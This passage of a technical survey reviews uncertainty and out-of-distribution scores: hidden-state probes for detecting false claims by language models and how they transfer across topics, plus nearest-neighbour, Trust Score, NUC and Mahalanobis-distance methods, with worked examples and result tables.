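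Shelmanov and colleagues left out the hidden states because including them made the head worse. On validation biographies, its AUPR was 64.2 with attention weights and probabilities, 58.2 with hidden states alone and 58.9 with all three. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. They attribute this to the large amount of topic-specific information in hidden states.

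The head was trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B, with claims labelled by GPT-4o, and tested on other topics. The table gives AUPR for detecting false claims. Of the scores that need no training on labelled claims, Claim Conditioned Probability is the best on all these topics. The hidden-state network is SAPLMA, an earlier probe with several layers.

| Topic | Random score | Best untrained score | Hidden-state network | Uncertainty head |
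|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head outperformed the hidden-state network on every topic here except landmarks. A head trained on English biographies from another model, Gemma 2 9B, also worked in German, where its AUPR was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the best untrained score. These are fairly easy forms of transfer, because every prompt is a request for encyclopedic facts about a well-known subject.

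### When probes transfer

Azizian and colleagues tested transfer between more varied tasks by training a linear probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on each of seven datasets and testing it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but in most other combinations they did much worse than a probe trained on the target dataset. Transfer involving biology or mathematics was especially poor. Training a probe on all six other datasets did not solve the problem.

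A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems can work on another. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was almost as good on competition problems from OlympiadBench as a probe trained on those problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but both probes outperformed all the baselines.

Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers transfer better to short answers than the reverse. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers when tested on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind probes trained on long answers when tested on long answers, however many training examples they had. This matters in practice because short answers are much easier to label.

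Obeso and colleagues' result on MATH, a transfer from invented entities to mathematical mistakes, seems to conflict with Azizian and colleagues' finding that mathematics is isolated. The length of the solutions alone could explain part of the result. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and the maximum tends to be higher when there are more tokens. Hard problems tend to have both longer solutions and more mistakes.

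### A general signal or cues from the dataset

If a language model represents truth in the same way for every subject, a probe that finds this representation should work for all of them. A probe could instead learn cues that predict errors only in its training data, such as a difficult topic or a type of question. Azizian and colleagues argue that probes pick up task-specific signals, partly because their probes' weight vectors point in different directions. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity between these vectors was below 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

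This geometric evidence is weaker than the failed transfers. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is far from a right angle. Probes at right angles can also give identical scores. If two features always have the same value, a probe with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) give the same score on every input, although their cosine is 0.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by including the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the similarity between two probes, w and v:

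wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

If each feature in the example has a variance of 1, every entry of Σ is 1 and so is the corrected similarity. In experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, the corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues propose that hidden states contain both general and specific signals of truth. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55, close to chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was told to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each, which shows that one direction can separate true from false in all of them. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind of falsehood, because its training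 data included every kind in the test. Many of the examples were lies or prepared statements, whereas an uncertainty score has to detect honest mistakes.

Sometimes the problem lies in the language model's representation rather than the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, then trained new probes on the altered text. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes. Their performance fell as the text became less like the language model's typical training text. The probes' training and test statements had the same alterations, so choosing better training data for the probe would not fix this.

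Flaws in the benchmarks can make probes look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a baseline that used only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, where the task is to detect statements that source documents don't support, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The test set had only about 100 examples, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one should have been visible.

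### What hidden states add

Question difficulty can help predict correctness across datasets without indicating whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of difficulty when answers to all questions were compared together, but they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the variation between test splits.

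If probes mainly recognize hard questions, they should work about as well on another language model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using hidden states from the end of the question. On full test sets, probes that read another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes that read the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

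Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, while in mathematics they had none. The factual advantage may be overstated, because any signal about the other model's success is misleading on these questions. It still suggests that hidden states contain some information about whether a model has recalled a particular fact.

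Probes can also evaluate text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through a second model and applied the second model's probe, which used adapters. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. The second model's hidden states can't contain the first model's uncertainty, so the probe must rely on the text and on what the second model has learned about the subject. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this explanation. A high score from this kind of probe is therefore closer to an outside judgment that the text may be wrong than to a measure of the first model's uncertainty.

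Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe of hidden states improves on a baseline that combines the question, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to recall the identifiers of known weaknesses and attack techniques, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little left to gain on that task, because for Qwen the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

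A probe can improve on this baseline only where the baseline is systematically wrong about some group of answers that the hidden states can identify, as the multicalibration theorem implies for loss predictors. A linear probe can be useful even if it doesn't improve on the baseline, because it needs only one answer to each question instead of repeated answers.

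## Nearest training examples in feature space

Nearest-neighbour methods store the feature vector h of every training input, rather than summarizing the training examples in weights as a probe does. They compute h for a new input and find the k stored vectors closest to it. If even the closest ones are far away, the training data contains little that resembles the new input.

The distance also gives an estimate of density, which is how closely the training data are packed around h. If r is the distance to the k-th nearest of n stored vectors with m features each, the estimated density is

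k / (n × v × rᵐ)

where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For fixed k and n, a larger distance always means a lower density, so the two rank inputs identically.

### Close to the data and still ambiguous

Suppose a network computes two features per image, the store holds six images, and k is 2. The cats are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the dogs are at (3, 1), (6, 0) and (6, 1). The classifier labels three new images as cats.

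| New image | Distance to second neighbour | Labels of the two neighbours | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 at (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | cat, cat | 6.1 |
| Image 2 at (3, 0.5) | 0.5 | cat, dog | 1.0 |
| Image 3 at (−4, 0.5) | 4.0 | cat, cat | 1.7 |

Images 1 and 2 are equally close to the training data, but image 2 lies between a cat and a dog in feature space. We need the neighbours' labels to detect this data uncertainty, since distance alone doesn't show it. We also need the distance, because the labels don't show that image 3 is far from every stored example.

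The last column, Trust Score, also uses the labels. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed this score, which is the distance from the input to the nearest stored example of any other class divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low value is a warning that the prediction may be wrong, and a value below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. As an input moves away from all the stored data, the two distances become nearly equal and the ratio approaches 1, so a value near 1 can mean either that the input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar.

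A single mislabelled image could distort the ratio, so the method can first remove the most isolated examples of each class, which are those farthest from their tenth nearest neighbour. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the classes are arranged, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees with it when the score is low. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on images like image 2.

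On five small tabular datasets, Trust Score separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 it brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. One likely reason is that the classifier has already learned from the neighbours' labels. It may already give image 2 a probability near 0.5, and then the neighbours add nothing. The neighbours help when the classifier is confident even though their labels are mixed.

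### A network that reads the neighbourhood

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, trained a small network to combine the neighbours with the softmax confidence. They call it the Neighborhood Uncertainty Classifier, or NUC. After storing the feature vectors of all training images, they repeat these steps for each training image:

1. Run the image through the frozen classifier to get its feature vector, predicted class and softmax confidence.
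2. Set the target to 1 if the prediction is right and to 0 if it is wrong.
3. Retrieve the k nearest stored vectors, leaving out the image's own.
4. Mark each neighbour with 1 if its label matches the predicted class and with 0 if it doesn't.
5. Feed the neighbours' vectors, their marks and the softmax confidence to the small network, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to the target.

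For a new input, the small network uses the results of the same retrieval and marking to estimate the probability that the classifier is right.

Step 3 excludes the training image itself because that image is in the store, at distance zero. Its mark would equal the target from step 2, since both come from comparing the image's label with the prediction. The network could copy that mark and ignore everything else, and it would then fail on new inputs, which are not in the store.

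The small network applies the same linear map to every neighbour and adds up the results, so the neighbours' order has no effect. A nonlinear function and a final linear layer turn the sum into the output. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, although the paper's formula includes only the term for right answers. A network could minimize this formula by always predicting "right", so the omission is probably a mistake.

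No OOD examples are necessary, but the classifier must still make some mistakes on its training images. ConfidNet has the same limitation.

### Why raw density was not enough

Ramalho and Miranda used an Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier trained on ImageNet. They first found that its misclassified images lie further from their neighbours than correctly classified ones do, and that the neighbours' labels disagree with the prediction more often. But neither distance nor label disagreement worked well enough alone. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The two simple scores use 200 neighbours, and NUC uses 10.

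| Score | Errors on ImageNet | Errors on distorted ImageNet images | OOD: new ImageNet classes | OOD: house numbers | OOD: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| Average distance | 77.2 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Share of matching labels | 81.8 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| NUC | 86.2 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 97.6 |

Average distance was 7.2 points worse than softmax confidence on ordinary ImageNet errors. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many misclassified images are still close to the training data and that the classifier can't tell the classes apart, as with image 2. The results for matching labels support this, since they recover 4.6 of the 7.2 points.

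NUC had the highest AUROC in every column, but softmax confidence is one of its inputs, so the neighbours contribute only the difference between the two rows, which is 1.8 points for ImageNet errors, 2.8 for new classes and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Rescaling the softmax to make its probabilities more accurate reduces the gain on errors to 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had a higher AUPR than NUC for detecting OOD images (98.4 against 97.9), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that NUC beat all the baselines.

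The OOD tests counted only correctly classified ImageNet images as familiar. This spares softmax confidence and NUC the usual penalty for flagging misclassified images.

NUC's results hardly changed with the number of neighbours, k, as long as it received the softmax confidence. Without the softmax confidence, the results depended strongly on k and got worse when k was very large, because the search then reached distant parts of the feature space.

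In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) replace Trust Score's fixed formula, which they say can't adapt to the data, with a small trained network. They find the nearest training examples in each class, convert their distances into similarities, and give these to the network along with the classifier's class probabilities. On tabular data, they report an average gain of 2% in AUROC over other methods. On one of those datasets, Adult, methods that used the classifier's output did better than Trust Score and other methods that used only the neighbours.

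### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use distance alone, and only for OOD detection. They scale each feature vector to a Euclidean length of 1. The uncertainty score is the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored vector.

Normalization matters because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. Suppose a stored vector is (10, 0), a familiar image has the vector (16, 12) and an OOD image has (3, 4). The familiar image is 13.4 from the stored vector and the OOD image is only 8.1 from it, so the OOD image wrongly appears more familiar. After normalization, the distances are 0.63 and 0.89, and the familiar image is closer. On ImageNet, the score was almost useless without normalization,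 which lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points to about 38%. Normalization also discards the vector's length, which GradNorm uses as a sign of familiarity.

If k is 1, a single odd training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If k is very large, the search extends beyond the relevant group of training images, and familiar inputs look distant too. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best k also fell to 1% of its former value, from 1,000 to 10. The density formula explains this, because k and n enter it only as the ratio k/n. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

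With a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five OOD sets, compared with 57.7% for softmax confidence and 38.0% for the energy score. Its advantage was less clear with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| FPR95 (%) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
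| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| k-th neighbour | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |

The nearest-neighbour score has the best average only because of its result on the textures collection. It does worse than the energy score on the other three collections, and its average AUROC is also lower (84.4 against 86.2).

The paper's main results come from networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the feature vectors of images from the same class. Training with this loss reduced the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 38.5%, but it requires a new classifier, so it can't improve a score added to an already trained network.

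### Access, storage and search time

All these methods require the training data, or at least its feature vectors. Someone who receives only a network's weights can't use these methods without suitable substitute data.

For ImageNet, Ramalho and Miranda stored 1.2 million vectors of 1,536 numbers each, which they report took up 5 GB. At the usual four bytes per number, the vectors would need 7.4 GB, so they were probably compressed. The ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues has 2,048 features, so the same number of vectors would need about 10 GB at four bytes per number.

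Keeping only a random sample of the training vectors can greatly reduce memory use and search time. With 1% of the vectors, or about 0.1 GB, the FPR95 on ImageNet was 54.3%, slightly better than the 54.7% with all of them. Searching the full store increased the time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds, while searching the sample added no measurable time. These results are for the plain distance only. Methods that use labels may need more examples, since 1% of ImageNet leaves only about a dozen per class. Ramalho and Miranda left finding a smaller set of neighbours to later work.

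Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that the store has no fixed size and that its search index needs updating whenever the training data change. They instead group the training images of each class into clusters and keep only the smallest and largest value of each feature in each cluster. One version of the score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside each cluster's ranges, then takes the lowest count among the clusters of the predicted class. Memory use then depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of images.

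### Dependence on the features and the metric

How well the distance score works depends on the features it compares. Sun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the score's FPR95 was 7.3% on iNaturalist and 39.9% on textures. With the ResNet-50, the score did better on textures (10.9%) than on iNaturalist (59.8%).

Euclidean and cosine distance find the same nearest neighbours when the vectors are normalized to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The choice between them can change the result without normalization or with averages over classes.

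Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, compared about twenty OOD scores. They used each score to search for the rotation, scaling or shearing that makes an image look most familiar, then classified the altered image. On rotated objects, scoring by nearest neighbours from the predicted class raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, while the energy score raised it only to 48.3%. The best score varied by dataset. It was plain nearest neighbours for handwritten digits, neighbours from the predicted class for a set of letters and digits, a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance for 3D shapes, and distance to class averages for sketches.

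Depending on how a network learned its features, images closer to the training data can even get worse predictions. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on features that networks had learned without labels, then checked whether images closer to the training data received more accurate predictions. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called SimCLR, τ was 0.25. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with another method, BYOL, it was −0.16, so closer images tended to get worse predictions.

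Park and colleagues instead find an image's 100 nearest neighbours in each of ten separately trained networks and measure how much the ten lists overlap. This gave a τ of 0.17 in the BYOL case. The method requires several networks, but they also describe a version that uses one network and adds random noise to its weights.

Sometimes the features contain almost no information that a distance could use to detect OOD data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested networks that predict physical properties of materials. They trained each network without one group of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, and used that group as the OOD data. Across 264 combinations of network, property and excluded group, the nearest-neighbour score with k = 20 had an average AUROC of 0.512. The best of 15 scores, cosine similarity to the single nearest neighbour, reached only 0.531.

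To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained probes on feature vectors labelled as familiar or OOD. For three of the five properties, the probes also did no better than chance, which suggests that the networks had discarded the difference, a form of feature collapse. For the other two, refractive index and shear modulus, the linear probes averaged 0.60, so the features held some information that the distances did not capture. But the low averages are partly harmless, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the network's predictions were at least as accurate on the missing group as on familiar materials.

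### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested which scores could identify the wrong answers of networks that use this spectrum to rank up to 256 candidate molecules. An ensemble of five networks ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of the test spectra, so a good way to reject answers would be valuable.

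The distance scores used normalized feature vectors from one member of the ensemble, with k = 100. In the table, 0 means that rejecting answers by their score removes all the wrong ones first, and 1 means that it does no better than random rejection. An answer counts as right if the true molecule is among the first 1, 5 or 20 candidates.

| Score | First 1 | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
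| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.893 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.453 | 0.390 |
| Confidence in the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |

Both distances performed about as well as random rejection. Confidence draws on all five networks, which gives it a slight advantage in the comparison, but not enough to explain such a large gap. With dropout applied to a single trained network, confidence still scored 0.397 for the first candidate. Jürgens and colleagues also tried other values of k, fewer feature dimensions and a different training loss, and the best result for any distance score was 0.886.

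Features learned for identifying molecules may not be arranged by how hard the identification is. The difficulty depends heavily on the list of candidates, which a distance between spectra doesn't take into account. A familiar spectrum can have 200 similar candidates while an unfamiliar one has only two. The number of candidates alone was a much better uncertainty score than either distance.

Neighbour labels could not have filled this gap directly. The benchmark excludes every test molecule from the training data, so no stored neighbour can have the right molecule as its label.

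## Mahalanobis distance to the training classes

A nearest-neighbour search compares each input with individual training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead summarises the training images by the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those means. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this summary takes up about 25 MB, compared with about 10 GB for the feature vectors of all the training images.

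### Distance in units of spread

To compute the covariance matrix Σ, the method subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class, then averages the products of the remaining deviations over the whole training set. The distance from a feature vector h to the mean μₖ of class k is

dₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

and the uncertainty score is the smallest dₖ over all classes. Strictly speaking, dₖ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.

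Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4, because a deviation of 2 is more common in the first feature than in the second.

The matrix also accounts for features that rise and fall together. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the point (1, 1) scores 1.1, while (1, −1) scores 10 because one feature is high when the other is low.

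Lee and colleagues justify the score by connecting it to the softmax. If the feature vectors of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and all classes are equally common, the probability of class k given h is proportional to exp(−dₖ/2). Expanding dₖ gives the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the same for every class, plus terms that are linear in h or constant. Dividing by the sum over all classes cancels the shared term and leaves an ordinary softmax over linear logits.

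The cancelled term grows as h moves far from all the classes. With a single feature of variance 1 and class means at 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 4h. At h = 2, the softmax confidence is 99.97%. At h = 10, it is even higher, although h is now 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean and the Mahalanobis score is 64.

Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest dₖ, which matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But this test depends only on which mean is nearest, so it is weak evidence about the shape of the class distributions.

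### Several layers and altered inputs

In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last hidden layer, so Lee and colleagues measured the distance at several layers and combined the results in a weighted sum. They also shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then measured the distance again, because this widened the gap between familiar and OOD images. The table shows the effect of each addition for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data.

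| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5 | 89.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 45.5 | 93.92 |
| With altered inputs | 7.7 | 98.30 |
| With several layers | 8.6 | 98.37 |
| With both | 3.6 | 99.14 |

Most of the reduction in FPR95 comes from the two additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the OOD source itself. When they tuned on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images instead, the FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, again with SVHN as the OOD data, the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1% and the AUROC fell from 98.4 to 84.4, which is still above the 79.5 for softmax confidence.

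Altering the input also requires a backward pass and another forward pass for each layer in the sum. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that later work has mostly returned to using only the last hidden layer.

### Subtracting a background distance

Every direction in feature space contributes to dₖ, including those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, reduce the influence of these directions. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance d₀ to this background from the distance to the nearest class:

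relative score = (smallest dₖ) − d₀

Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and both features have a variance of 1 within each class. Only the first feature distinguishes the classes. Across both classes, the first feature has a variance of 10 and the second still has a variance of 1.

| | Distance to nearest class | Background distance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
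| Familiar image at (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 7.15 | −0.9 |
| Unfamiliar image at (1, 0) | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The familiar image looks more unusual by the ordinary distance because its second feature is large. That feature adds 6.25 to both of the image's distances, so subtracting one from the other cancels the 6.25 and puts the two images in the right order.

The same cancellation can make the relative score miss an extreme input. An image at (3, 20) is 20 standard deviations from the class mean in the second feature, but its relative score is also −0.9. A ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested on ImageNet behaved like this. Changing from the ordinary to the relative distance lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 64.6%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 61.2%.

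Ren and colleagues examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The OOD images had clearly larger distances than familiar images only along the 120 directions with the most variance. Distances along the other directions separated the two groups poorly but made up a large part of the total distance. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for this pair of datasets and three others.

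| Familiar data and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genomic sequences | Trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned ViT | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| User requests (CLINC) | Fine-tuned BERT | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |
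| Genomic sequences | Fine-tuned BERT | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |

The relative score helped most where the ordinary distance was weakest. It led softmax confidence by at most 2.5 points in these rows, and the two were practically equal on genomic sequences with the fine-tuned BERT. The lead was larger with BiT, a fine-tuned convolutional network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, BiT reached 94.94 with the relative score and 85.65 with softmax confidence.

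After fine-tuning, the subtraction was mostly unnecessary on images and user requests. Before fine-tuning, it raised BERT's AUROC on user requests from 75.48 to 91.98. Afterwards, the ordinary distance reached 97.92 without it. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on labelled data removes features that all inputs share.

Genomic sequences didn't follow this pattern. As a small convolutional network trained on these sequences, the AUROC of the ordinary distance reached 66.19 early on, then fell to 53.10 while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy, so the features must still have held useful information at the end of training, but the ordinary distance had become worse at extracting it.

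### Why short feature vectors look familiar

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score works much better with some networks than with others. NINCO is a test set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, cleaned of any images that belong to an ImageNet class. On NINCO, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, and 31.3% with a ViT-B of similar size. SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% compared with 84.5%.

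They traced the difference to the Gaussian assumption. The squared length of a feature vector is a sum over many features, 1,024 in SwinV2-B. If the features of a class were Gaussian, the random variation in this sum would mostly average out, so all vectors of the class would have nearly the same length. SwinV2-B's feature vectors vary much more in length than that, both within a class and between classes. The lengths for the better-performing ViT are roughly what would be expected under the Gaussian assumption.

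The spread of the features also differs between classes, although the method uses one covariance matrix for all of them. Müller and Hein measured the average squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, and found 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT.

A shared variance can make short vectors look familiar. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes. Class A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and class B has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. A plain black image with a feature value of 0 scores 2²/5, or 0.8. An ordinary image of class B with a value of 13 scores 3²/5, or 1.8, so the black image looks more familiar. If each class had its own variance, the black image would score 4 and the class B image would score 1.

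To test the effect of length directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of all NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. Doubling the OOD vectors reduced SwinV2-B's FPR95 to zero, while halving them caused every OOD image to be scored as in-distribution. A vector of zeros, which contains no information about any image, was also scored as in-distribution.

This weakness explains why the score fails on some very easy inputs. Images of a single colour, such as black, and some kinds of noise produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis score for SwinV2-B accepted at least 10% of the inputs in 10 of 17 simple tests of this kind. For a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, it did so in 14 of the 17.

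Natural OOD photographs are less predictable. In many of the networks, NINCO images tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, the opposite of the pattern GradNorm relies on. In these networks, the Mahalanobis score detects many of the OOD photographs with long vectors but misses those with short ones.

### Scaling features to unit length

*Mahalanobis++* addresses this problem by dividing every feature vector by its Euclidean length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. Nearest-neighbour scores already used the same scaling. For SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's result without scaling. It also eliminated all the failures on simple images for SwinV2-B and the ViT pretrained with CLIP.

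Scaling also made the spreads of SwinV2-B's classes more similar, reducing the measure of difference from 0.26 to 0.12. The false alarms became somewhat less concentrated in particular classes. At the 95% threshold, the rejected ImageNet images came from 634 of the thousand classes before scaling and 728 afterwards.

Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet classifiers that other groups had trained. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. The first column of results covers five OOD sets, including NINCO.

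| Score | Five OOD sets | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis with unit length | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis with unit length | 38.9 | 43.2 |

Scaling the features to unit length improved the ordinary distance for 41 of the 44 classifiers and the relative distance for 39. With scaled features, subtracting the background distance no longer helped on average. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

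Two of the three exceptions, including the ViT that did well on NINCO without scaling, were ViTs trained with "augreg", a particular combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had little to correct, and it raised their FPR95 by 2 to 3 points. The third exception was the ResNet-50 mentioned above. Scaling lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%.

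Small changes in fine-tuning can determine whether the unscaled distance works. A variant of the augreg ViT started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in its fine-tuning on ImageNet, including the learning rate and augmentation. It was slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 69.8% instead of 31.3%. Scaling recovered much of this loss, reducing the variant's FPR95 to 45.9%.

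### Feature collapse

Scaling changes how a score uses the features, but it can't separate an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the network maps both to the same features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common cause of this feature collapse in networks trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. When every training image is a tissue slide, features that distinguish tissue slides from other pictures don't help the network predict the class, so regularization tends to remove them.

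Yang and colleagues used the effective rank to measure how many directions the features really use. To compute it, they divide the variance in each direction by the total variance, take the entropy of these shares, and raise e to that power. If two directions each have half the variance, the effective rank is 2. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on each of eight datasets. On six, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two, images of rocks and of household waste, had much more variety within each class, and their features had a much higher effective rank.

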